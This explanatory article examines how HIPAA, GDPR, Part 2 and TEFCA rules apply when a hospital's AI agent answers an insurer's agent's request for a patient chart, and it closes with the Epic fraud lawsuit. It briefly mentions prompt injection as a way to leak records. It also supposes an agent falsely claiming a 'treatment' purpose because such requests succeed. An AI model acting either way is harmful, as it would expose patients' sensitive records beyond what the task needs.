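# Enforcing data minimisation when AI agents request sensitive records from one another

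## What happens when one AI agent asks another for a sensitive record?

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect, use and disclose no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. Data-protection laws in many countries include it, and HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has its own version, the minimum-necessary standard. Applying the principle to medical records is an old problem. An insurer wants evidence before it pays for an operation, but the hospital's chart covers much of the patient's life, so somebody has to pick out the relevant pages.

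People have usually handled requests for sensitive records. Hospitals, insurers and patients now also use AI agents to fetch, summarise and share records, and one organisation's agent can send a request to another's without anyone reading the request or the reply. The requesting agent has no obvious reason to ask for less, because a missing document holds up its task and an extra one does not. The agent that answers can release a patient's entire chart in seconds. Data minimisation therefore needs a check between the request and the chart, and where that check can go depends on how such requests work.

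### Agents, tools and messages

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading data and sending messages. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes a basic loop in which the model works out a next step towards its goal, takes it, looks at the result and repeats until it has finished. A chatbot's privacy filter could be placed at the final answer alone, but an agent can also leak data through the queries it writes, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and its memory.

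A tool is software that the model can call, such as a database search. Most agents in health care research reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, by Anthropic, presents it as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers had to maintain for each data source. The agent sends a server the name of a tool and some arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. In a hospital, the tool might be a record search, with a patient's identifier and a type of entry as the arguments. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that under the July 2026 version, the server handles every request independently, with no protocol-level session linking one to the next. A hospital that wants to know how much one requester has retrieved over twenty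 calls must therefore keep that count itself.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers the traffic between agents. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives its aim as letting independent agents exchange information without access to each other's internal state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, lists four objects that the protocol standardises. An agent card is a public file with the agent's identity, abilities, address and method of authentication. A task is the unit of work, with a state such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". A message carries text, files or structured data. An artifact is what the task produced, which here would be the record or a summary of it. None of the four is a statement of purpose or a limit on data, so organisations that want either have to write it into the messages or add it on top of the protocol.

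The agents also cannot see each other's internal workings. The client gets a card, a task number and the task's states, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. This suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but it means that a hospital cannot inspect the insurer's agent to find out what happened to a chart.

### Records and the networks that carry them

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), maintained by the standards body Health Level Seven International (HL7), is the standard that represents health records as typed items that software can query. An item, called a resource, might be a Patient, a Condition, an Observation or a Claim, and standard codes fix its meaning. In a January 2026 article on FHIR and agents, HL7 gives the example of a laboratory value of "7.5", which means nothing without its units and context. Typed items help with minimisation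 because a requester can ask for knee imaging from the past year without requesting the rest of the chart. The US government's guidance page *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* suggests such restrictions, by resource type or time window. Filtering by type can still disclose unneeded information, because a surgeon's note is a single item and its free text may mention the patient's antidepressants.

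A health information exchange (HIE) is a network through which separate organisations query and share patient records. A hospital that joins one can find a patient's records at other members without building a link to each. TEFCA and Carequality are two US frameworks that set common rules so that members of one network can query members of another. A query under TEFCA carries an exchange purpose, such as treatment or payment. The *Connectathon 40 Track Report* (2025), from an HL7 event where developers test their systems against one another, includes an entry from the network operator Health Gorilla that places insurers' statements of benefits under "Payment". The party requesting the data normally chooses the exchange purpose.

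### A request for 200 entries

In a hypothetical case, a surgeon orders a knee operation, which the patient's insurer must approve before paying for it, a step known as prior authorisation. The insurer's agent (the requesting agent) asks the hospital's agent (the record-holding agent) for the patient's complete chart, which has 200 entries. The record-holding agent controls access to the chart and answers the request.

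Eight of them are relevant to the decision: the surgeon's order, two consultation notes, an X-ray report, an MRI report, a summary of physiotherapy, a record of a steroid injection and a record of the anti-inflammatory drugs the patient has tried. The other 192 include 14 psychiatric notes, 9 entries from addiction treatment and 12 on reproductive health. The remaining 157 are routine records, such as those of vaccinations and an old wrist fracture.

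Two measures describe how well an answer fits the task. *Excess disclosure* is the share of released items that the task did not need. *Shortfall* is the share of needed items that the record-holding agent withheld.

excess disclosure = unneeded items released ÷ all items released

shortfall = needed items withheld ÷ all needed items

| What the hospital's agent releases | Items released | Needed items among them | Excess disclosure | Shortfall |
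|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chart | 200 | 8 | 192/200 = 96% | 0/8 = 0% |
| Everything on bones and joints | 20 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 0/8 = 0% |
| A cautious selection | 6 | 6 | 0/6 = 0% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Exactly the needed entries | 8 | 8 | 0/8 = 0% | 0/8 = 0% |

In information retrieval terms, the two measures are one minus precision and one minus recall. Neither is much use alone. An evaluation that checked only whether the insurer got its evidence would give a perfect score for releasing the whole chart. One that counted only excess would reward an agent for sending a single X-ray, even though the claim would then fail.

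Both measures also count every entry equally, so two unneeded vaccination records produce the same score as two unneeded psychiatric notes, although few patients would consider the two disclosures equally serious. Both measures work only if someone can identify which eight entries the task needs, which is harder for a vague task than for a knee operation with a written coverage policy.

### From the task to onward use

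A request can go wrong before it leaves the insurer. The instruction "Decide whether to approve this operation" doesn't name any documents, so the insurer's agent has to work out which ones it needs. The prior-authorisation process that HL7 describes settles this in advance. The surgeon's order triggers a query about whether the insurer requires authorisation. If it does, the insurer's agent sends the hospital a questionnaire tailored to the operation and the patient. Logic built into the questionnaire defines which data it needs and fills them in from the chart. The hospital submits the result, and the insurer's agent compares the evidence with the clinical guidelines. An agent that follows this process has a list of the data it needs before it receives any records. But HL7 also counts it as a strength of agents that they can deal with gaps by "autonomously retrieving more information",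 and an agent with that freedom can just as easily skip the questionnaire and ask for everything.

The request is the next weak point. An A2A message can hold plain text, so "send the complete chart" is as well-formed as a list of eight items. A request also reveals information about the patient. The recipient learns that the patient wants a knee operation, and might learn from a carelessly written request that the insurer suspects a history of addiction.

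Then the hospital has to establish who is asking. The requester could be an impostor or, less obviously, a genuine agent of the insurer acting beyond its authority, so the check has to cover the organisation, the agent and the person or department behind it. The federal guidance describes identity, authorisation and delegation for agents as "still evolving". Josephson (2026), in *Who is asking for the patient's data?*, reports on a demonstration of how health plans could reuse one another's identity checks, though each plan still has to decide for itself who may access a patient's record. Confirming the requester's identity does not determine how much data it should get.

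The requesting agent also makes a purpose assertion, its own statement of why it wants the data. In the knee case, it would assert payment. The agent receiving the request can't tell on arrival whether the assertion is true. Even a true assertion may be too broad to help, because "payment" fits a request for 200 entries as well as it fits a request for 8.

Inside the hospital, the record-holding agent retrieves the data by querying the FHIR server. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. If the hospital's agent can read all 200 entries, it may load them all to choose eight. The psychiatric notes are then in its working text, where a mistake or an attack can release them. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

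The hospital's agent may disclose too much or too little. It may attach the whole chart, or write a summary that mentions the addiction treatment in passing. It may also leave out the steroid injection, and the insurer then refuses the operation for lack of evidence. In A2A, a task can enter a state called "input required", in which the hospital's agent pauses and could ask which entries the insurer needs and why. But the hospital has to build an agent that does this.

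The last stage is onward use, after the data has left the hospital. The insurer's agent may save the chart to memory, and Lahjouji and Colaco warn that data held there from one session can surface in another and reach a different user. The agent may also forward the chart to another agent that looks for fraud or sets prices. The hospital sees only that its task reached the state "completed".

### When a flow of data is proper

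Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is a better guide to these failures than secrecy, because the insurer has good reason to see the X-ray. The theory holds that a flow of data is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. It describes every flow by five parameters: the subject of the data, the sender, the recipient, the type of data and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the data moves.

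| Parameter | A proper flow in the knee case | The flow that the insurer's agent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The hospital, through its agent | The hospital, through its agent |
| Recipient | The insurer's authorisation department, through its agent | The insurer's authorisation department, through its agent |
| Data type | Eight entries about the knee | All 200 entries, psychiatric notes and addiction treatment among them |
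| Transmission principle | Only for the decision on this operation | For "payment", with no stated limit on later use |

The first three rows are the same for the good flow and the bad one, so an identity check, which examines the sender and the recipient, allows both. A purpose assertion addresses the fifth row but not the fourth. If the insurer's agent later forwards the psychiatric notes to a pricing agent, the recipient also changes, creating a new flow that needs its own justification.

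Four related ideas are easy to confuse. Minimisation limits how much data is shared, in this case to the eight entries the insurer needs. Purpose limitation restricts what the insurer may do with those entries, so that it doesn't use evidence for a knee operation to set a premium. Consent is the patient's permission to share data, but a patient can consent to sharing far more than is needed. Confidentiality is the duty to keep data from people who have no right to it, and an insurer that guards all 200 entries perfectly meets that duty even if it never needed 192 of them.

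### How much of this already happens

Insurers' AI systems already draw on exchanged records. In November 2026 the US insurer Oscar Health announced that new members can opt in, while setting up their accounts, to having their records retrieved through TEFCA for use in its app and its AI system, Oswell. *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records* (Pennic, 2026) calls this one of the first such production deployments by an insurer. HealthEx, which retrieves the records, searches 90% of US clinical care locations. The request relies on the patient's own right of access and returns the complete medical history, so nobody selects eight entries from it.

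Prior authorisation is moving in the same direction. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts and the hospital system Tufts Medicine are automating it together through the company Humata Health, as Pennic reported in *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and NEHEN* (2026). A federal rule requires FHIR interfaces for the process from January 2027, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A* with an executive of the software firm Cohere Health. It also gives insurers 72 hours for urgent decisions and seven days for ordinary ones, which is a strong reason to automate. These arrangements put software, and increasingly agents, on both sides of the knee case, but they run over fixed interfaces and do not require two agents to negotiate.

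Open dealings between agents of different organisations are much rarer. The booking service Zocdoc opened its appointments to patients' own agents in October 2026, which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" in an industry still wary of them (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). Appointments are also far less sensitive than medical charts.

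Research on health care agents is even more limited. *Emerging Agent Communication Protocols for Healthcare AI Systems* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) searched for health care studies that had implemented MCP or A2A and found thirteen. Ten used MCP, one used A2A and two used both. None reported a prospective clinical validation with real patients, and the review lists verifying agents' identity among the critical gaps. One early prototype that combines the protocols, described in *Agentic conversation on OMOP CDM* (Möller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues), turns questions into database queries. In a first version with small language models, 60% of the queries ran, and the team rated 46.7% as medically valid. Current models would surely do better, but the figures suggest how early this work was in 2025.

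HL7's community is testing a looser arrangement, conversational interoperability, in which agents first agree in ordinary language on what data they need and then fetch it through FHIR. It had its own track at the September 2025 connectathon. Orion Health, a vendor of health data systems, describes demonstrations at an HL7 connectathon that included simulated prior authorisations and a cardiology referral agent that checked insurance and booked appointments. When one structured message failed to parse, the agents agreed on another format and completed the task. This flexibility is the approach's appeal, but it is also a concern for data minimisation, because agents that can renegotiate a format can also renegotiate the amount of data. Orion Health says the approach is not widely used and that identity, consent and audit remain unresolved. There is also no finished standard. Vreeman (2025),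 writing as HL7's chief AI officer in *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI*, expected the adaptation of MCP and A2A to FHIR to be explored in future.

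## What do the minimum-necessary and purpose-limitation rules require?

HIPAA limits how much of a medical chart the insurer's agent may request and how much the hospital's agent may release, even if the two agents agree to share more. The law applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers that bill electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors that handle PHI for them. The hospital and the insurer in the knee case are both covered entities, and a software company that runs an agent for either one is usually a business associate.

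Under the minimum-necessary standard, section 164.502(b) of the federal health regulations, an organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum its purpose needs whenever it uses the data, discloses it or requests it from another covered organisation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) put that duty on covered entities alone. The current wording, which J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces, adds business associates, so the company running the agent can itself break the rule.

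### Duties on each side of a request

The duties are in section 164.514(d) of *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. For use inside the organisation, a hospital must identify which people or classes of people on its staff need PHI, which categories they need and on what conditions. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. The provision is written for people with jobs, and an agent has no job title, so the hospital has to decide whose access the agent gets.

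With a ward doctor's access, the agent could read all 200 entries. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, accepts access that broad for staff involved in treatment, according to its *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. But an agent that answers insurers isn't involved in treatment, so access closer to a billing clerk's would fit the rule better.

A hospital must have policies that limit its routine disclosures to the data reasonably necessary. These can be standard protocols, and nobody has to review each release. For any other disclosure, the hospital must write criteria and review the request individually against them. The insurer has the same two duties for the requests it sends. Insurers authorise knee operations every day, so both sides could work from one protocol that lists the evidence for that operation. A request outside the protocol needs individual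 review. The regulation does not specify that a person must do the review. In its 2008 guidance on networked exchange, *How may the HIPAA Privacy Rule’s minimum necessary standard apply*, HHS accepts automation for routine requests but warns that complex ones "may not lend themselves to automation".

Another rule limits the insurer's request for the complete chart. A covered entity may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. However, according to the short answers in HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, an organisation needs no case-by-case justification if its policies already document that certain purposes require the entire record. An insurer might write such a policy for disputes over a long hospital stay, but it would struggle to defend one for knee operations when 8 entries are enough.

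The standard also doesn't require the hospital to send exactly 8 entries. HHS describes it as a reasonableness standard that should be consistent with professional judgement, and says organisations need not limit a disclosure to what is absolutely needed. A hospital that sent all 20 bone and joint entries might still comply, particularly if picking out the 8 would take a nurse an hour. An agent can pick them out in seconds, so organisations may well be expected to select more carefully as selection gets faster. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold, so a score for excess disclosure can't settle by itself whether a release was lawful.

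### The exceptions, and the pull of the word "treatment"

HHS lists six cases in which the minimum-necessary standard does not apply:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by a provider for treatment;
- disclosures to the patient;
- uses and disclosures under the patient's written authorisation;
- uses and disclosures that another law requires;
- disclosures to HHS itself for enforcement;
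- uses and disclosures that HIPAA's own rules on standard electronic transactions require.

The last exemption covers the data elements that a standard authorisation transaction requires, but not a chart that the hospital attaches in addition.

The exception for patients, which Oscar Health's retrieval service depends on, is becoming more important. On 19 November 2026 HHS published a new privacy rule, which takes effect on 19 January 2027 according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule halves the time for answering patients' requests to 15 days. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it also defines "personal health applications", which include apps that fetch records for patients through TEFCA. More complete charts will probably be shared this way, with the patient's consent as the main limit.

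Treatment is the largest exception. It exists because a clinician often can't know in advance which part of a chart will matter. The anaesthetist for the knee operation should know about the patient's addiction treatment before choosing painkillers, but the insurer doesn't need to. HIPAA defines treatment as care that providers give, coordinate or manage, so an insurer cannot claim the exception for prior authorisation.

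Suppose, however, that a rehabilitation clinic's agent asks for the same 200 entries "for treatment". Neither the clinic's request nor the hospital's answer then has to be limited to what is necessary. Releasing the 192 entries that a decision on the knee doesn't need is lawful under the "treatment" label but a likely violation under the "payment" label. Anyone who wants a whole chart therefore gains by calling the request treatment, and health networks have already had disputes over false treatment claims. An agent could start using the "treatment" label without any intent to deceive, if requests marked "payment" keep coming back incomplete and requests marked "treatment" don't.

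Insurers may also be able to cite care coordination as a purpose exempt from the minimum-necessary standard. HHS's proposal for the new privacy rule included an exception for care coordination and case management, as Fenwick's *HHS’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) linked the exception to disclosures involving health plans. Both law firms wrote before HHS issued the final text, so their accounts cover only the proposal. Under such an exception, an insurer's agent arranging the patient's physiotherapy could request the chart without the limit that applies when it decides whether to pay for the operation.

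The final rule does let covered entities disclose PHI to more recipients without the patient's authorisation, including social services agencies and community organisations that help coordinate the patient's care, according to the investor newsletter *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026). The newsletter gives July 2027 as the compliance date. Many of these recipients are not covered entities, and HIPAA generally stops protecting data once it reaches an organisation that the law doesn't cover.

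### When a hospital may trust the request

The hospital can sometimes rely on the insurer's request instead of working out for itself what the insurer needs. Under a provision known as reasonable reliance, it may treat a request as the minimum necessary if that is reasonable in the circumstances and the requester belongs to one of four groups. Public officials and professionals working for the record-holder must state that the data is the minimum necessary, and researchers must supply documentation from a review board. The fourth group is other covered entities, such as the insurer. The eCFR text lists no such condition for them, so the insurer doesn't have to state that anyone considered how much to ask for.

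A record-holder does not have to rely on the requester's judgement of what is necessary. HHS notes that the record-holder "always retains discretion" to make its own decision, so a hospital can program its agent to question every request from an insurer.

It is unclear whether reliance is still reasonable when software writes and answers thousands of requests. The guidance dates from between 2002 and 2008 and does not deal with language models. There is a case for allowing reliance, because the insurer has its own legal duty to limit requests and knows its coverage policy better than the hospital does. HHS also allows a network to act on covered entities' requests as the minimum necessary, where appropriate, without checking each one. If every hospital questioned every request, patients would wait longer for operations.

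The case against letting the hospital rely on the insurer's request starts from HHS's description of reliance as trust in the requesting party's judgement about the minimum. If the insurer's agent asked for the complete chart by default, nobody at the insurer exercised any judgement. Each agent may leave it to the other side to narrow the records, so the insurer's agent asks for everything and the hospital's agent releases it. A clerk who asks for too much does it one patient at a time, but a badly written instruction, repeated over 1,000 knee operations like this one, would transfer 192,000 unneeded entries.

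The rule is probably best read as making reliance depend on how the request was produced. If the insurer's staff wrote and reviewed a protocol for knee operations and its agent asks only for items on it, the hospital is relying on a human decision that software carries out. A request for the complete chart with no justification deserves less trust, because the insurer is not allowed to ask for an entire record without a specific one. The hospital's agent can at least ask for that justification before sending anything.

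The hospital must also verify the identity and authority of a requester it doesn't know. This duty is separate from deciding whether to rely on the request.

### Limits on purpose in HIPAA and in Europe

HIPAA restricts later use mainly through broad categories of permitted purpose. An insurer may use PHI for payment and for "health care operations", which include quality reviews, fraud detection and underwriting (assessing risk to price insurance). The minimum-necessary standard applies to each of these uses, and other laws limit how far insurers can base premiums on health. But HIPAA has no general rule that evidence submitted for a knee operation may be used only to decide on that operation.

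It does have narrower rules of that kind. If an insurer receives PHI in order to price a policy and the customer then doesn't take the policy, the insurer may use the data only for that purpose or as the law requires. An organisation that receives a "limited data set", from which the sender has removed names and other direct identifiers, must sign an agreement that fixes the permitted uses and binds any agents it passes the data to. (The regulation's "agents" are people and companies acting for the recipient.)

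Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(c) requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. "Payment" alone would be a poor description of a specified purpose. A much better one would be "to decide whether the policy covers this knee operation", which the hospital's agent could also use to identify the relevant entries.

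The GDPR sometimes allows an organisation to use data for a new purpose. The organisation has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person and the safeguards. An insurer might justify checking the knee evidence for a forged signature, but using it in advertising would be much harder to justify.

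The GDPR also has no equivalent of HIPAA's treatment exception to minimisation. A European rehabilitation clinic might well have good reason to ask for a large part of a chart, but it must be able to justify the request. In a prostate cancer research project, a pharmaceutical company asked for the records of all active patients at the participating medical centres. Most of those patients did not have prostate cancer, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected the request as disproportionate under the minimisation principle. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) recounts the case.

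In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber, a lawyer at the risk-software company Riskonnect, recommends assessing every field and data feed an agent can reach before deploying it. Webber asks whether a purchasing agent needs entire litigation files when a supplier's risk score might be enough. In the knee case, the insurer might need only confirmation that the patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy, not the therapist's notes. This method suits a task with a known list of evidence, but it is harder to apply to an agent that decides what to look up as it goes. Webber warns that choosing lookups this way can extend processing beyond the purposes people were told about.

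### Addiction-treatment records

Nine entries in the chart concern addiction treatment. If they come from a federally assisted addiction programme, a stricter set of US rules, 42 CFR Part 2, protects them. The rules are meant to let people seek help without fear that their records will be used against them. HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026* describes the result as a two-tier system for health privacy.

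Outside emergencies and a few other cases, a Part 2 programme needs the patient's written consent to disclose substance use disorder treatment records, even for treatment or payment. Part 2 also limits each disclosure to what its purpose requires, including disclosures for treatment, which HIPAA exempts from its minimum-necessary rule. Polsinelli's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* notes that HHS finalised amendments to Part 2 in 2024. These brought its rules closer to HIPAA's. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations, and a covered entity that receives records under that consent can generally pass them on under HIPAA's rules. Using the records in legal proceedings against the patient still requires specific consent or a court order.

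A hospital can tag entries from its addiction clinic and have its agent withhold them unless there is valid consent. Even with consent, the insurer doesn't need those entries to make a decision about a patient's knee. If a surgeon's note mentions methadone, the hospital may have to find out where the surgeon got that information before it knows which rules apply.

The 14 psychiatric notes have less protection than many patients might expect. HIPAA requires a separate authorisation for most disclosures of "psychotherapy notes", but the term covers only a therapist's counselling-session notes that are kept separate from the rest of the record. Ordinary psychiatric notes in the main chart fall under the same minimum-necessary standard as the X-ray.

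### The penalty for withholding

A hospital that shares too little can violate the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which prohibits information blocking. This means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The prohibition applies to health care providers, developers of certified health software and health information networks. Developers and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Providers can lose Medicare payments, but only if they knew that the practice was unreasonable. The prohibition covers insurers only if they also act in one of these roles, so in the knee case the duty falls on the hospital.

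The two laws conflict less than they seem to. Withholding information is not information blocking when another law requires it, and HIPAA requires the hospital to limit what it sends for payment. The hospital can therefore withhold the 192 entries with some confidence. Withholding the record of the steroid injection is riskier because the insurer needs it.

A treatment request is harder to limit because HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard doesn't apply to it. To trim the chart, the hospital needs some other ground, such as the Cures Act's exceptions for protecting privacy or preventing harm. In 2008 HHS told networks that they could apply minimum-necessary policies even to treatment, but that advice is eight years older than the Cures Act. A hospital that followed it today would have to check that its policy fits one of the exceptions. A false treatment claim therefore avoids the minimum-necessary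 standard and gives the hospital a reason to fear refusing.

A hospital is more likely to hear complaints about releasing too little than too much, because requesters notice missing entries, while patients rarely learn that an insurer received 192 entries too many. If the hospital tunes its agent to avoid complaints, the agent will probably release too much.

### Does minimisation suit AI?

Some organisations argue that a strict reading of minimisation would make AI worse. One is the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton. The firm and more than 85 companies help fund it. The Centre wants regulators to treat minimisation as a flexible test of necessity, not a limit on volume. In a 2025 paper, it argues that developers often can't predict which data will be relevant, and that a system may need more data to be accurate or to avoid bias. It also wants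 organisations to be able to reuse data for socially valuable purposes. A similar argument could apply to an agent reviewing a knee operation. The proof that the patient tried physiotherapy might be in a general practitioner's note that no protocol lists, and an agent that never sees the note may refuse the operation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues the other side in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), submitted to HHS. It warns that generative AI has given companies "a nearly infinite appetite for more data", and objects in particular to insurers that use AI to screen claims for costly care they can refuse. On this view, an insurer's agent with the whole chart has more material to justify a refusal, and the patient may never know which entry it used. EPIC correctly adds that using AI in a medical practice doesn't change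 HIPAA's limits on use and disclosure, but its statement that organisations may use PHI only when "strictly necessary" goes further than the reasonableness standard HHS describes.

Neither document measures how seeing less of a chart affects an agent's decisions. The think tank's better arguments also concern training, where developers look for patterns across many people. It accepts that a deployed system typically processes less data, and that agents which choose their own data pose particular problems for minimisation. It also cites Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which rejects processing data merely because it might be useful later, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which points out that more data does not automatically improve performance.

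Much of the disagreement is about how broadly an organisation may define its purpose. Almost any entry in a patient's chart might help to build the best possible reviewing system, but most of the chart is irrelevant to a decision on one knee operation. For the narrower purpose, the think tank's own five-step test offers a way to settle the matter with evidence. An organisation defines the purpose and how it will measure success, considers less intrusive alternatives, shows that it needs the amount of data it has chosen, limits retention and reviews the decision. The third step includes asking whether the benefit of extra data levels off. An insurer could run its agent on past cases with 8, 20 and 200 entries and compare the decisions with those of expert reviewers. If the full chart made no difference, the insurer would have little justification for requesting it. If it did help, the insurer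 could find out which entries mattered and add them to the protocol.

### What software can check

| Rule | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | Whether every item is on the protocol for the operation | Which items belong on the protocol |
| Entire records | Whether the request covers the whole chart and cites a written policy | Whether the policy's justification is sound |
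| Treatment exception | Whether the requester is a registered provider and states "treatment" | Whether it is really treating the patient |
| Reasonable reliance | Whether the requester is a covered entity and how the request compares with its earlier ones | Whether trusting this request is reasonable |
| GDPR purpose limitation | Whether the new use matches the recorded purpose | Whether a different purpose is compatible |
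| 42 CFR Part 2 | Whether an entry carries an addiction-programme tag and a valid consent exists | Whether free text elsewhere reveals the treatment |

People can do some of the judging in advance. Once clinicians and insurers have agreed on the evidence needed for a knee operation, software can apply their list to every routine request, and staff can spend their time on the unusual ones. This doesn't work for checking a request's stated purpose. A genuine clinic can send a correctly formatted request marked "treatment" for someone who has never been its patient, and the hospital's agent would need evidence from outside the request to detect this.

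## What happened when health networks relied on a stated purpose?

US health networks already let software answer record requests based on a stated purpose. In January 2026 Epic, the country's largest vendor of medical records software, and four health care organisations sued a group of companies, alleging that they obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by falsely claiming to be treating patients. A hospital's AI agent that accepted stated purposes would depend on the same kind of claim, although this case concerns companies rather than AI agents.

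### How a query reaches a hospital

A clinic usually joins TEFCA or Carequality through an intermediary that is already connected. TEFCA's main intermediaries are Qualified Health Information Networks (QHINs), and Carequality's are "implementers". The intermediary checks the clinic, lists it in a shared directory and carries its queries to other members, such as hospitals. A hospital's software then looks for the patient and returns records, normally without involving staff.

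Under both TEFCA and Carequality, each query states a purpose, and the requester vouches for it. TEFCA uses a code for the purpose, and the current list of codes took effect on 3 August 2026. The Sequoia Project, which runs TEFCA under a federal contract, says in *Exchange Purposes (XPs)* (2026) that including a code is an "attestation" that the query follows the rules. Carequality (2023) permits eight purposes, and a member that asserts one "certifies" that its request qualifies.

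The code also determines whether the hospital has to answer. These are the main TEFCA codes:

| Purpose | Code | Does the record-holder have to respond? | May it charge a fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment linked to a documented clinical event | T-TRTMNT | Yes, if it is a health care provider | No |
| Other treatment | T-TREAT | No, but it should | No |
| A patient's access to their own records | T-IAS | Yes | No |
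| Payment | T-PYMNT | No, it may choose | Yes |
| Health care operations | T-HCO | No, but it should | Yes |
| Public health | T-PH | No, but it should | Yes |
| Eligibility for government benefits | T-GOVDTRM | No, but it should | Yes |

A few exceptions apply, for instance where the law prohibits the disclosure. Carequality's looser 2023 policies "strongly encouraged" members to answer queries made for treatment or by patients, and left answers for every other purpose optional.

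When TEFCA requires a response, the hospital must return at least the data it holds from a federal list of standard types, including diagnoses, medications and clinical notes. For payment requests, the two sides can agree on which data the requester needs and the hospital will return. The insurer's agent in the knee case would have to use the payment code, so the hospital could insist on sending only the eight entries, or decline to answer over the network at all. A clinic using the treatment code that requires a response would get a broader answer, free of charge. The network's rules therefore add to the advantage that treatment requests already have under HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard.

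The Sequoia Project limits the mandatory code for this reason. Its *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation* (2026) explains that a required response gives the requester "broad, automated access" to patient records. Only approved providers, certain government health bodies and the companies acting for them may use the code. Insurers may not, even on a provider's behalf. The provider needs a documented clinical event for each patient, such as an appointment or a referral, and may not send rapid queries about many patients without one.

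However, the hospital can't easily check the clinical event. The same rules require a query to include a date range, the provider's identification number and, if the provider knows it, the patient's insurance number. The query doesn't have to identify the appointment or referral, so evidence of the event stays with the requester.

### How an intermediary vouches for a clinic

A QHIN has to sponsor a clinic before the clinic can use the mandatory code. Under the Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Vetting Process* (2026), the sponsor submits the clinic's name, address, website, provider number and evidence that HIPAA covers it. The other QHINs then have at least five business days to object. If the sponsor can't resolve an objection, it can ask the QHINs to vote on the clinic, and if they disagree, it can ask the federal health IT office to decide.

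From January 2027, the evidence must be a document showing that the clinic made a standard electronic transaction, such as an insurance claim, in the previous 90 days. Until then, a listing in a Medicare directory is also enough, but the other networks get at least 40 business days to object. Carequality's 2023 policies required only a provider number, a state licence or a laboratory certificate.

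A recent insurance claim is decent evidence that a clinic treats patients, but not that it treats the particular patient named in a later query. Under the vetting rules, an applicant's secondary use of the data also typically doesn't justify an objection from a network. This is somewhat reasonable, since HIPAA lets real clinics reuse records for billing and quality reviews, but it means vetting does little to enforce purpose limitation.

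A clinic may authorise a software company to send its queries, and that company may authorise another. Each company has a written agreement with whoever authorised it, but the hospital may be several contracts away from the clinician whose patient the query is about.

TEFCA carried too many documents for people to review each one. The Sequoia Project (2026) counted 10 million documents exchanged through it in 2024, 464 million in 2025 and 415 million in the first three months of 2026, or about 4.6 million a day. *What Makes TEFCA Different*, from the federal health IT office (ASTP), argues that automated exchange needs more trust before a member joins. If nobody questions individual requests, the network has to rely mainly on its admission check to prevent misuse.

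### What Epic and the other plaintiffs allege

Epic filed the suit on 13 January 2026 in a federal court in California, with the health IT provider OCHIN and the health systems Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health Care. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, which is both a QHIN and a Carequality implementer. Other defendants include companies it connected, such as RavillaMed, GuardDog Telehealth and SelfRx. The Sequoia Project's case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, lists claims of fraud, aiding and abetting fraud, breach of contract, computer abuse and unfair competition.

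The plaintiffs allege that the companies said they needed records for treatment, then marketed them to lawyers seeking people with particular conditions to join mass lawsuits. The figure of nearly 300,000 covers only patients of organisations that use Epic's software. Epic says the companies also took an unknown number of records from elsewhere, including the veterans' health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*.

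According to the complaint, the companies hid their business behind shell companies, fictitious websites and false provider numbers. They also allegedly put "junk" information into patients' records to make it look as though they provided care. The plaintiffs say this endangered patients and wasted clinicians' time (MedCity News, 2026). Both networks expect members that request records to share their own, so a company that only took records would stand out.

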